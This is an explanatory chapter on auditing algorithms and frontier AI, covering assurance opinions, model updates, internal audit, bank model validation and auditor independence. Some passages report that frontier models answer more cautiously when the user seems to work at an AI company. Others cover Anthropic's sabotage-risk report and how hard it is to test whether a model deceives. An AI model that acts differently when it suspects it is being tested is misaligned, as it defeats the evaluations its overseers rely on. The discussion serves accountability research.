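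Whether errors are material depends on more than their size. Suppose the system had wrongly declined 30 disabled applicants, which is 0.07% of all applications and within the permitted error rate. The auditor could still treat the errors as material, because the standard's qualitative factors include a breach of the law and the number of people affected. But under the standard, the auditor judges materiality by what matters to the report's intended users, who in this case are the bank's staff. Unless the engagement names the applicants as intended users too, their interests count mainly to the extent that the bank cares about them.

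### Reasonable and limited assurance

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the lender's statement complies with the criteria in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The materiality threshold is the same for both because readers need the same information.

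At the lender, a limited engagement might consist of interviews, a comparison of monthly approval rates and a check of 100 decisions. If the auditor found no errors in those 100, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 3%. The auditor might also have missed the 2,000 applications, although it would have had to investigate further if it saw any sign of a material error. The report on a limited engagement must state that its assurance is substantially lower. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels.

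### The opinion and the report

The auditor's conclusion depends on whether the evidence shows an error or is missing, and on how much of the claim the problem affects.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The claim holds in all material respects | The logs confirm both figures |
| Qualified | A problem is material but confined | The approval ratio is wrong, the error rate is sound |
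| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | Both figures are badly wrong |
| Disclaimer | Too much evidence is missing to conclude | The lender deleted four months of logs |

Based on these findings, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the lender's statement complies with the criteria, except for the omission of 2,000 applications, which raised the reported ratio from 0.87 to 0.93. This wording could mislead a reader who cares mostly about sex discrimination, because the most important finding is in the exception. The IAASB also allows a separate conclusion on each part of a claim, so the auditor could instead give an unmodified conclusion on errors and an adverse one on approval rates, which would be clearer.

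Management might prefer to correct its statement and admit that the ratio was 0.87, which breaches the criterion. The statement would then be accurate, but the system would still fail. The auditor then normally gives a qualified or adverse conclusion on the system itself. But if the engagement terms require an opinion on the statement, the auditor gives an unqualified one and draws attention to the failure in a separate paragraph. A reader who sees only the words "unqualified opinion" could conclude that the system had passed.

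Management might also ask to drop the approval ratio from the audit once it sees the result. The auditor must not agree without a reasonable justification, and must not disregard evidence it has already collected.

The signed report identifies the criteria, the work done, the level of assurance and any significant limits on the measurements. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing reports on AI evaluations omit comparable details, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. Lam and colleagues go further than the accountants' standard and require auditors to publish at least the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the opinion. Without that information, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and someone else then has to check the auditor's work.

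### Which parts carry over from finance

Most of this procedure applies to algorithms with little change, including the written claim, the verification of evidence and the judgement about materiality. Brown, who also co-wrote the criterion audit paper, objects to projects that reinvent rules on independence and credible reports when accountants already have them. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, Esther Mallowah, the British-based accountancy body's head of technology policy, agrees that auditors can apply the standard to AI but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

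Lam and colleagues list several things that financial auditors have and AI auditors lack. Investors know what each of the four standard financial audit opinions means. AI audits have no widely accepted equivalent, although European platform law prescribes its own set of opinions. Financial auditors also work under established independence rules and a regulator. Little prevents an AI auditor from making its audits easy to pass to win clients, so companies can shop around for a favourable opinion, and a firm that adopts strict rules for itself may lose business.

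Readers also use the opinion differently. A company's accounts for last year describe a closed period, but the bank will use the opinion on January to June to decide whether to finance loans that the system approves in the following year.

### Why an opinion goes stale

An auditor has no duty to keep testing after signing the report, but it must respond if it later learns of a fact that would have changed the opinion, such as a hidden set of logs. The release of version 4.3 of the model in August does not require a response, because that version did not exist during the audited period. The opinion on version 4.2 stays valid while the lender uses version 4.3.

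The lender at least knows when it updates its own model, but a company that rents a language model from a provider may not know when that model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

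One bias kept its general direction, with models investing more in founders from elite universities in all 16 runs. In the surviving model this advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, and it varied among the replacement models. A user could therefore still learn about a type of bias from an old audit, but the audit's figures no longer described the model in use. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases the study could check. The paper recommends that a change of model trigger a new audit, and that providers attach a version number to every response.

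Comparing the old and new versions of a model on the same cases is a sensible way to re-audit it, but the result can depend on how the auditor calculates uncertainty. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the gap in true positive rates between two groups. They calculated each audit's uncertainty interval from the same data by two common methods. The cautious method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the other audits undecided. The alternative gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, which raised the share of conclusions that were wrong from about 4% to about 10%. In 13 of the 43, the audit found that the update had reduced the gap when it had not.

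More data does not always remove bias from an audit's estimate. Suppose an old model has no gap between groups and a new one has a gap of five percentage points. In any sample, chance will make the old model's rates differ slightly, and an auditor who measures the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, will always record zero or more. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, this adds about two points to the old model's gap on average and almost nothing to the new one's, so the auditor estimates an increase of about three points instead of five. Ceross and Zhu show that averaging results from ten such periods makes the estimate steadier but leaves the bias in place. An auditor should therefore choose and justify the statistical method before seeing the results. The auditor should also report the rates for each group, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group does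 worse.

### Audits of whole systems

The lender's problem arose in the identity check, before any application reached the model, so an audit of the model alone would have missed it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on audits that examine how an AI system's parts interact with each other, with their users or with other systems. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

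Of those 58 documents, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised a way of auditing rather than applying an existing method. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", and more than half did not specify an auditor role. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together they aimed to assess 33 qualities. Some, including a study of software that classifies skin cancers, claimed to audit a system but measured only the model.

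By comparison, the aerospace industry requires independent auditors, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system. The review does not measure how commercial auditors work, because it drew mainly on academic databases and its searches date from November 2024. It does show that an auditor testing a system like the lender's from end to end had little published research to rely on at that point.

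### Opinions on frontier models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies and verify any agreed slowdown in development. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of this kind. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argued that a million documents are useless to auditors who cannot talk to the staff, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

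Testing the models themselves raises a further problem, because their answers can depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones did not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

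The finding undermines the sampling calculation, which is valid only if the model responds to a test as it would to any other request. If a model recognises tests, even 3,000 clean results may not bound how often it fails in ordinary use. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it does not "think" anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that reading random samples of real use won't help anyone anticipate new problems.

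There can also be more evidence than people can read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. METR used AI to analyse them, spent roughly $400,000 on computing credits and was still unsure whether the AI's account was reliable. An auditor could reread a random sample by hand, but under the 3/*n* rule, people would have to check about 300 passages and find no mistakes to show that the AI misread fewer than 1% of them.

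Supporters of starting now say the current arrangements are weak. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. They accept that standards are at an early stage, but argue that relying on what companies choose to disclose will become less tolerable as systems grow more capable. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote outside audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarised its idea as stopping AI companies from assessing themselves.

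The two sides are partly talking about different claims. A developer might claim that it ran every safety test in its published policy before releasing a model. An auditor can check this today by inspecting the records, rerunning some of the tests and interviewing staff, and can give reasonable assurance if the evidence is good. The developer might also claim that the model will not deceive its users, but nobody yet knows how to draw a sample for testing this that the model treats as ordinary use. Under the accountants' rules, an auditor who does not expect to obtain the necessary evidence must refuse the engagement. Audits can therefore begin with claims about what companies did while researchers work on tests of how models behave.

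## Auditors inside the company and their work with developers

An auditor needs records and explanations from the people who did the work to check what a company did. Internal auditors can gather both while developers are still building the system and can easily change its design. But they depend on the company for their jobs, so their findings are of little use if the executives whose work they examine can suppress them.

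Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, separates two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it means any audit by an organisation's own staff. In corporate governance, it means a permanent unit that reports to the board of directors rather than senior management and assesses how well the company manages its risks. Data scientists who test a colleague's hiring model for bias are doing an internal audit only in the loose sense.

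### The three lines model

Large companies commonly divide their risk work according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would fill each role in an AI company:

- Developers and data scientists are the first line. They own the risks that their work creates. The head of each project answers for its risks, and an executive such as the chief technology officer answers for all projects.
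- Risk, legal and compliance staff are the second line. They write policies, supply expertise that developers lack and challenge the developers' judgement.
- Internal audit is the third line. It checks the work of both other groups, reports to the board and takes no part in building products.

Most board members work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may leave out bad news. The chief risk officer estimates the size of a risk for the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how much to trust that estimate.

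At the vendor of the CV-screening tool, the three groups might divide the work like this:

| Stage | Developers and data scientists | Risk and compliance staff | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Describe the tool's purpose and foreseeable harms | Explain equality law and set a limit for the impact ratio | Checks that somebody owns each risk |
| Data | Record where the CVs and labels came from | Advise on privacy and question the labels | Traces a sample of CVs to their source |
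| Training | Log versions, settings and rejected designs | Track whether teams follow the testing policy | Checks that the logs are complete |
| Testing | Measure results for each group and report failures | Challenge the measurements and request more tests | Repeats some tests or hires outsiders to attack the tool |
| Launch | Propose a launch and list known limits | Advise for or against it | Tells the board whether the decision followed company rules |
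| Use | Monitor results and fix faults | Count incidents and update policies | Checks that the fixes worked |

Developers supply most of the evidence that the other teams rely on. In return, developers get clear limits and legal advice early enough to act on them, and internal auditors show them weaknesses in their process.

The Institute revised the model in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the three roles and distinguishes assurance from advice. An internal auditor may advise the vendor's data scientists on designing a bias test, but may not make management decisions, such as whether to launch.

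In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better but still limited. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this doesn't show that risk actually declined. Critics also say that when several groups are in charge of risk, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Risk staff may not realise that they see only what the developers choose to show them.

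### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing a system before launch against the company's own declared principles. Most of its authors worked at Google. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

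In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors a requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, but do little work on the system. They bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups because developers can't always see their own assumptions. A mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger, while one by the photo booth would probably only annoy a customer.

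In the mapping stage, the auditors produce a map of who built what, a map of the development process and notes from interviews with engineers. The interviews matter because choices that each seemed reasonable on their own, such as which dataset to use, can combine into a harmful system. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the foreseeable ways a product could fail. For the photo booth, they identify autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling as groups the camera might exclude.

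For artifact collection, the auditors draw up a checklist of required records, and the developers supply them. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that only 22.1% of the faces in its training data are of people over 46.

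During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and record the results. They then draw up a risk chart grading each danger as high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers write a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors collect the records in a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, and write a summary report. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and switch the feature off by default. It might cancel the child abuse tool.

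Like most published frameworks, the procedure does not set a threshold for passing, although Raji and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of a tolerable level of risk from safety engineering. The auditors' role is also ambiguous, because they help write the remedy and so resemble the risk staff in the three lines model more than its internal auditors. A company that adopts the procedure would still need someone else to tell the board whether the remedy worked.

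### Model validation in banks

Banks have long separated the people who build models from the people who check them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, centered on "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

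Validators of a credit-scoring model examine its theory and assumptions, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and watch for signs that it is getting worse. Internal audit checks whether the validation was rigorous but doesn't repeat it. Risk staff in an AI company do much the same job as validators, but their work meets the definition of effective challenge only if they can get a model changed.

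On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the same main parts of validation. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the structure of the bank's risk management function. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

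The guidance recommends effective challenge but does not require it. A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a large bank's statistical credit score but not a language model that summarises the applicant's documents for a loan officer. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents. It also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

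### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Schuett concluded from public information that frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that signs the code must assign responsibility for assuring the board that its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, but the code does not specify who should do this work.

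The paper compares options using professional standards and examples from other industries. Its ratings of cost and delay are informed judgements, because it does not report a trial at an AI company.

| Design choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | Models, the systems around them, governance | Audits of models reveal dangerous abilities most directly, but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
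| Who audits | Employees, employees with outside specialists, an outside firm | Outsiders look more independent, but the company must share more secrets with them |
| How often | Yearly, two to four times a year, on demand, continuously | More current findings usually take more of the developers' time |
| What auditors see | Anything from organisation charts to the trained model itself | Less access weakens the assurance, and more access raises the risk of leaks |

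An audit of governance alone can miss the main problem, as can a management system certificate. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched a known weakness that attackers then used. An audit of monitoring systems can show whether the company would notice users getting round a model's safeguards, but not how often those users succeed.

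Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can then handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility, but it is harder to tell who is responsible for each finding. A fully outsourced audit function is quicker to set up, but the outside firm may have conflicts of interest if it also sells the company advice. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from an outsourced function to a shared one and then to a largely in-house team.

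Timing is harder to solve. The paper cites an average gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company could release three models between annual audits. The paper suggests yearly audits for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for selected high-risk areas. Automated checks could run continuously on logs and access controls, but someone would then have to audit those checks. Audits also take a lot of work. An illustrative plan in the paper allots 100 days to the single question of whether the company's tests correctly detect a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

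### Where the relationship breaks down

Auditors often depend on developers to explain the system. If an auditor asks the CV vendor's data scientist whether the model uses race, the data scientist may honestly say no, without realising that postcode acts as a substitute for it. The auditor can check the answer against the model's inputs and results, but needs enough technical skill to know to do so. Written procedures can also mislead, because staff may not follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found systematic failures to follow documented procedures. They recommend interviews, walkthroughs and incident records as evidence of what staff do in practice.

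Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies with commitments to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause could delay a launch and would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett proposes that internal auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations.

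Reviews that delay releases may make the auditors unpopular. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks and provide only limited assurance. If releases are 110 days apart, a review begun after the model is finished would take up about two fifths to half of that time. Auditors can avoid part of the delay by starting at the planning stage, as Raji and colleagues propose, but they can't test a finished model before it exists. Auditors may also come to side with the managers they are supposed to monitor, as research has found some internal auditors do in other industries. The research also found that people often see internal auditors as intervening too late.

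A third problem is that data scientists may audit their own work. Few people understand frontier models well, so a company may be tempted to recruit its auditors from the teams that build them. Gomez and colleagues warn that people can be less independent when they audit controls they recently helped design, and recommend a cooling-off period. A similar conflict arises when developers evaluate a model during training. To address it, a separate team can test the model before release with prompts the developers have not seen, which also prevents the developers from tuning the model to the test.

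When the records an auditor needs do not exist, Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write them afterwards or require the product team to do so. Documents written afterwards are better than none, but they are weaker evidence than notes made at the time. The team already knows how the model turned out and may remember its reasons selectively, and auditors are badly placed to judge documents they wrote. Routine deletion can also remove records. In a sample finding that Gomez and colleagues wrote to illustrate an audit report, the company had erased the conversations it needed to investigate an incident, and the auditors recommended keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days.

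### What developers must record

According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers often skip documentation because they work on several fast-moving projects and regard it as slow and optional. Requirements for AI are also less specific than those in health care. The paper points to the EU's AI law, which requires data governance, technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. It also notes that some companies may deliberately obscure their processes and cite trade secrets to keep outside auditors away.

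For the CV-screening tool, a later audit would need at least the following records:

- where each set of CVs came from, who labelled it and what the developers removed
- every version of the model, with its settings, code changes, intended uses and test results for each group
- who approved each important decision, on what evidence and over whose objections
- the inputs and score for each applicant, the model version that produced the score, and whether a recruiter overruled it
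- complaints, incidents and the changes made in response

Version numbers can be wrong, so Gomez and colleagues suggest checking cryptographically that the model the company tested is identical to the one it released. They also suggest that auditors search the minutes and decision records for occasions when the company's safety policy stopped or changed a project. If there are none, the policy may never have affected a decision. Systems that keep learning after launch have no fixed training set to examine, so their developers would have to save regular copies of both the model and the data it learned from.

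A Dutch case shows that such records can help auditors find discrimination, but can also go unused for years. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used a simple set of rules to choose students for fraud checks, based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The agency later gave its data and documentation to outside auditors, who found that the rules indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

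### Early access and outside trust

The main argument for inside auditors is that they can prevent harm. Outsiders usually examine a system after launch, when it may already have hurt people. Inside auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, and recommend that the company abandon a product. Schuett adds that companies may refuse to share current research with outsiders. An internal audit unit that reports to the board can also protect whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for reporting a danger could go to that unit, which doesn't answer to the manager.

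Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, as Raji and colleagues concede. Without care, their audits can become reputation management. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Whether anything changes after a bad finding depends largely on the company's goodwill.

Inside and outside scrutiny worked together in the case of Twitter's image-cropping software, which chose the part of a photo to show in previews. In 2020 users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they raised the problem first even though Twitter's in-house team had better access. Twitter published the code, which let outsiders check the result for themselves, and ran a contest for them to find biases in it. Its own team and independent researchers both confirmed the bias, and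 the company stopped using the software for most previews.

That kind of openness is harder when publishing a model could help attackers. Anthropic had an internal team review its report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, then asked METR for an outside review. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, instead of inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence. It then assessed where the report's support was strong and where it was limited. METR's review made the report more credible, but it could have missed an error that Anthropic's own staff had also missed. Anthropic also published the internal team's review, so readers can compare the two.

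## Independence of outside auditors and who pays them

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report because Anthropic asked it to, and most outside audits of AI begin in a similar way. The auditee chooses the auditor, usually pays the fee and supplies most of the information. The auditee can therefore influence the result without asking for a favourable one, by hiring a firm known for lenient work, replacing a strict one the following year, or answering questions so slowly that the auditor runs out of time.

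Auditors may care about their reputation and professional standards, but Brookings argues that the need to sell their services ultimately decides which of them survive. Financial auditors have some reason to resist this pressure, because they face scrutiny when a client with false accounts collapses. Ernst & Young faced it after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. A company does not collapse because its hiring tool discriminates, and applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so a lenient algorithm auditor has less to fear. Brookings adds that if a court later found discrimination in a tool an auditor had cleared, the auditor would share the liability only if its contract said so.

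Evaluators of the most advanced models depend on the companies that build them for access as well as money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, some of which have reportedly restricted access and demanded results at very short notice. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

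### Four kinds of independence

Financial independence is the most familiar kind of auditor independence. The usual rule forbids a fee that depends on the audit's result, but it does not cover future fees. Suppose a vendor of hiring software pays its auditor $50,000 a year, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. This year's fee is the same whether the software passes or fails, but failing it could cost the auditor $200,000 in later fees.

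Some professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier developers could stay below those limits, because there are so few developers. A firm with six clients that pay equal amounts gets about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they have. Former employees of a private company may find it hard to meet the rule for lead auditors, since they often cannot sell their shares quickly.

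Independence of employment is at risk when auditors used to work for the organization they audit or hope to work there later. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before a former employee can audit the organization and before an auditor can join it. A long period could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. The subcontractor could then end up doing the real work while the lead auditor is in charge in name only. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help, as it has improved results in financial auditing.

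A firm that designed a vendor's bias test is not independent if it later audits that test, because it is reviewing its own advice. The usual remedy is to bar firms from auditing their own advice or, more strictly, from selling any consulting to audit clients. This disadvantages the vendor, because the firm that found a fault may know best how to repair it.

An auditor with no such ties can still lose independence of judgement. After several years with the same client, an auditor may start to accept the developers' view of which risks matter. Rotation brings in someone with fewer settled assumptions, but the replacement has to learn the system from the beginning, which is a serious drawback when the system is complicated. The United States requires rotation in financial audits of public companies, where the lead partner must step down after five years. Auditors also protect their judgement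 by keeping control of the methods, the scope and the wording of the report.

Disclosure applies to all four kinds, and Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers must still judge how much it matters. California, Illinois and the European Union have gone further and written independence rules into law.

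### The audits of HireVue and pymetrics

Brookings compared two early audits of hiring software, which differed in who carried them out as well as in how much testing they involved. HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy that specialises in algorithm audits. Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with specially designed tests, worked with researchers at Northeastern University.

| | HireVue | Pymetrics |
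|---|---|---|
| Payment | Contract with the vendor | Grant, delivered before the results |
| Evidence | Documents on one assessment, and conversations | Documents, data, source code and seven models |
| Finding | The assessment met a legal bar for non-discrimination | The modelling process met a legal bar for non-discrimination |
| Publication | Vendor placed the audit behind a non-disclosure agreement | Auditors kept the right to publish, but code and data stayed confidential |

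ORCAA acknowledged in its report that the audit was not representative of HireVue's models and did not cover the types of model most likely to be biased. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. ORCAA had also suggested improvements to HireVue's modelling, so it was both auditor and adviser in the same engagement.

Pymetrics said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until it complied. In summer 2020, the researchers mainly checked whether the source code did this, according to *Algorithm Audits*, a summary by the lead auditor, Christo Wilson. They did not tell pymetrics in advance what they would examine. They chose some of the models at random from those built for recent clients, and ran invented data through the code to look for failures.

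This audit was better, but its scope was narrow. A tool's code can apply the four-fifths rule correctly even if the tool is poor at predicting who will do a job well. The auditors also did not publish the finished models' bias statistics, so readers could learn that the models passed but not by how much.

Frida Polli, then chief executive of pymetrics, co-wrote the paper that reported the audit of her company, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). Working together probably made it easier to explain the system in detail. But an accountant would not write an audit report with the client's chief executive, and readers of a joint paper cannot easily tell which judgements are the auditors' own.

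Brookings thinks it matters that the more thorough auditors had other means of support, while ORCAA depended directly on audit contracts. It is plausible that this affected the audits, but two cases cannot establish it. Both vendors paid their auditors, but pymetrics also agreed to share its code and let the researchers publish, terms that HireVue might have refused even to a university. Brookings recommends that auditors be paid before they deliver the results, have no other financial relationship with the auditee, and agree in advance on narrow exceptions to their right to publish.

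### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu developed the argument about audit washing in a 2022 report for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, they start from the vagueness of the word "audit", which laws and companies often use without specifying who does the audit, which part of the system it covers, at what stage, or against which standards. A company can therefore assess itself, or hire outsiders to assess it against its own goals, and present the result as independent scrutiny. Such an audit is at best meaningless and at worst distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it was supposed to reveal.

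Computer Weekly gives the example of Meta's first human rights report, which the company produced itself in July 2022. The report covered real risks, but campaigners said it had failed to properly examine the effects of Meta's surveillance-based business model.

Goodman and Tréhu's main remedy is common standards. Where people cannot agree on them, auditors should at least state clearly which standards they used, and preferably not invent their own. Goodman and Tréhu consider internal audits inherently untrustworthy as evidence for the public.

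The HireVue case fits this argument well, since the company publicised a narrow audit in a misleading way. The pymetrics case is harder to classify because the auditors tested the company's own claim, but did so against a federal guideline and with access to the code. The argument explains how an audit can mislead, but not how often this happens or whether buyers believe such audits. It also shows a limit of independence rules, since an auditor with no ties to the vendor can honestly confirm a trivial claim.

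### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement.

The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things:

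- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent agencies to repeat a random selection of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant's reading as compliant when it was not. Plants audited under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

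The result shows that the same profession, working under the same pollution limits, can report far more honestly when its incentives change. Because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together at the treated plants, the effect of each is unknown. A government that only paid auditors from a central pool could not count on the same improvement.

The design would transfer fairly well to compulsory bias audits of hiring tools. A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on vendors, and have a second firm recompute a sample of impact ratios from the original logs. The vendor would have to keep those logs and the model version that produced the scores so that the second firm could repeat the work.

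Assigning auditors at random is less suitable for frontier models. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its users. Random assignment also requires many auditors who can replace one another. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many specialise in a single risk, such as biological weapons. A developer that volunteers for an audit can also withdraw if it dislikes the auditor it is assigned.

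Other proposals would change only who pays. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and payments from business customers, but recommend none of them because the evidence is limited. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers finance a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such a fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the developers as a group unless somebody else controlled the fund and chose the evaluators.

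### AEF-1 and the evaluators of frontier AI

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards for their work. Brundage and colleagues describe the forum's AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. As an auditing standard, it does not specify how safe a model has to be.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. Its practice covers five areas:

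- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the planned release, and also requests one without safety filters to see what the model could do if someone got round them. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Payment never depends on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts nothing from others, and its reports disclose which applies.
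- **Autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its report. Developers see the report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information.
- **Methods and results.** The report describes the tests, the tools and the model settings in enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. A developer may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio discloses whether any omissions materially affect its conclusions.

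The standard permits an evaluator to accept a developer's money under certain conditions. The organisations that follow it also wrote it, and SecureBio's compliance is self-reported.

Evaluators have different financial policies. Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI systems, generally charges developers the market rate because it believes a functioning industry should pay evaluators fairly. It refuses grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and excludes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest. METR relies on donations, but developers give it free access to their models.

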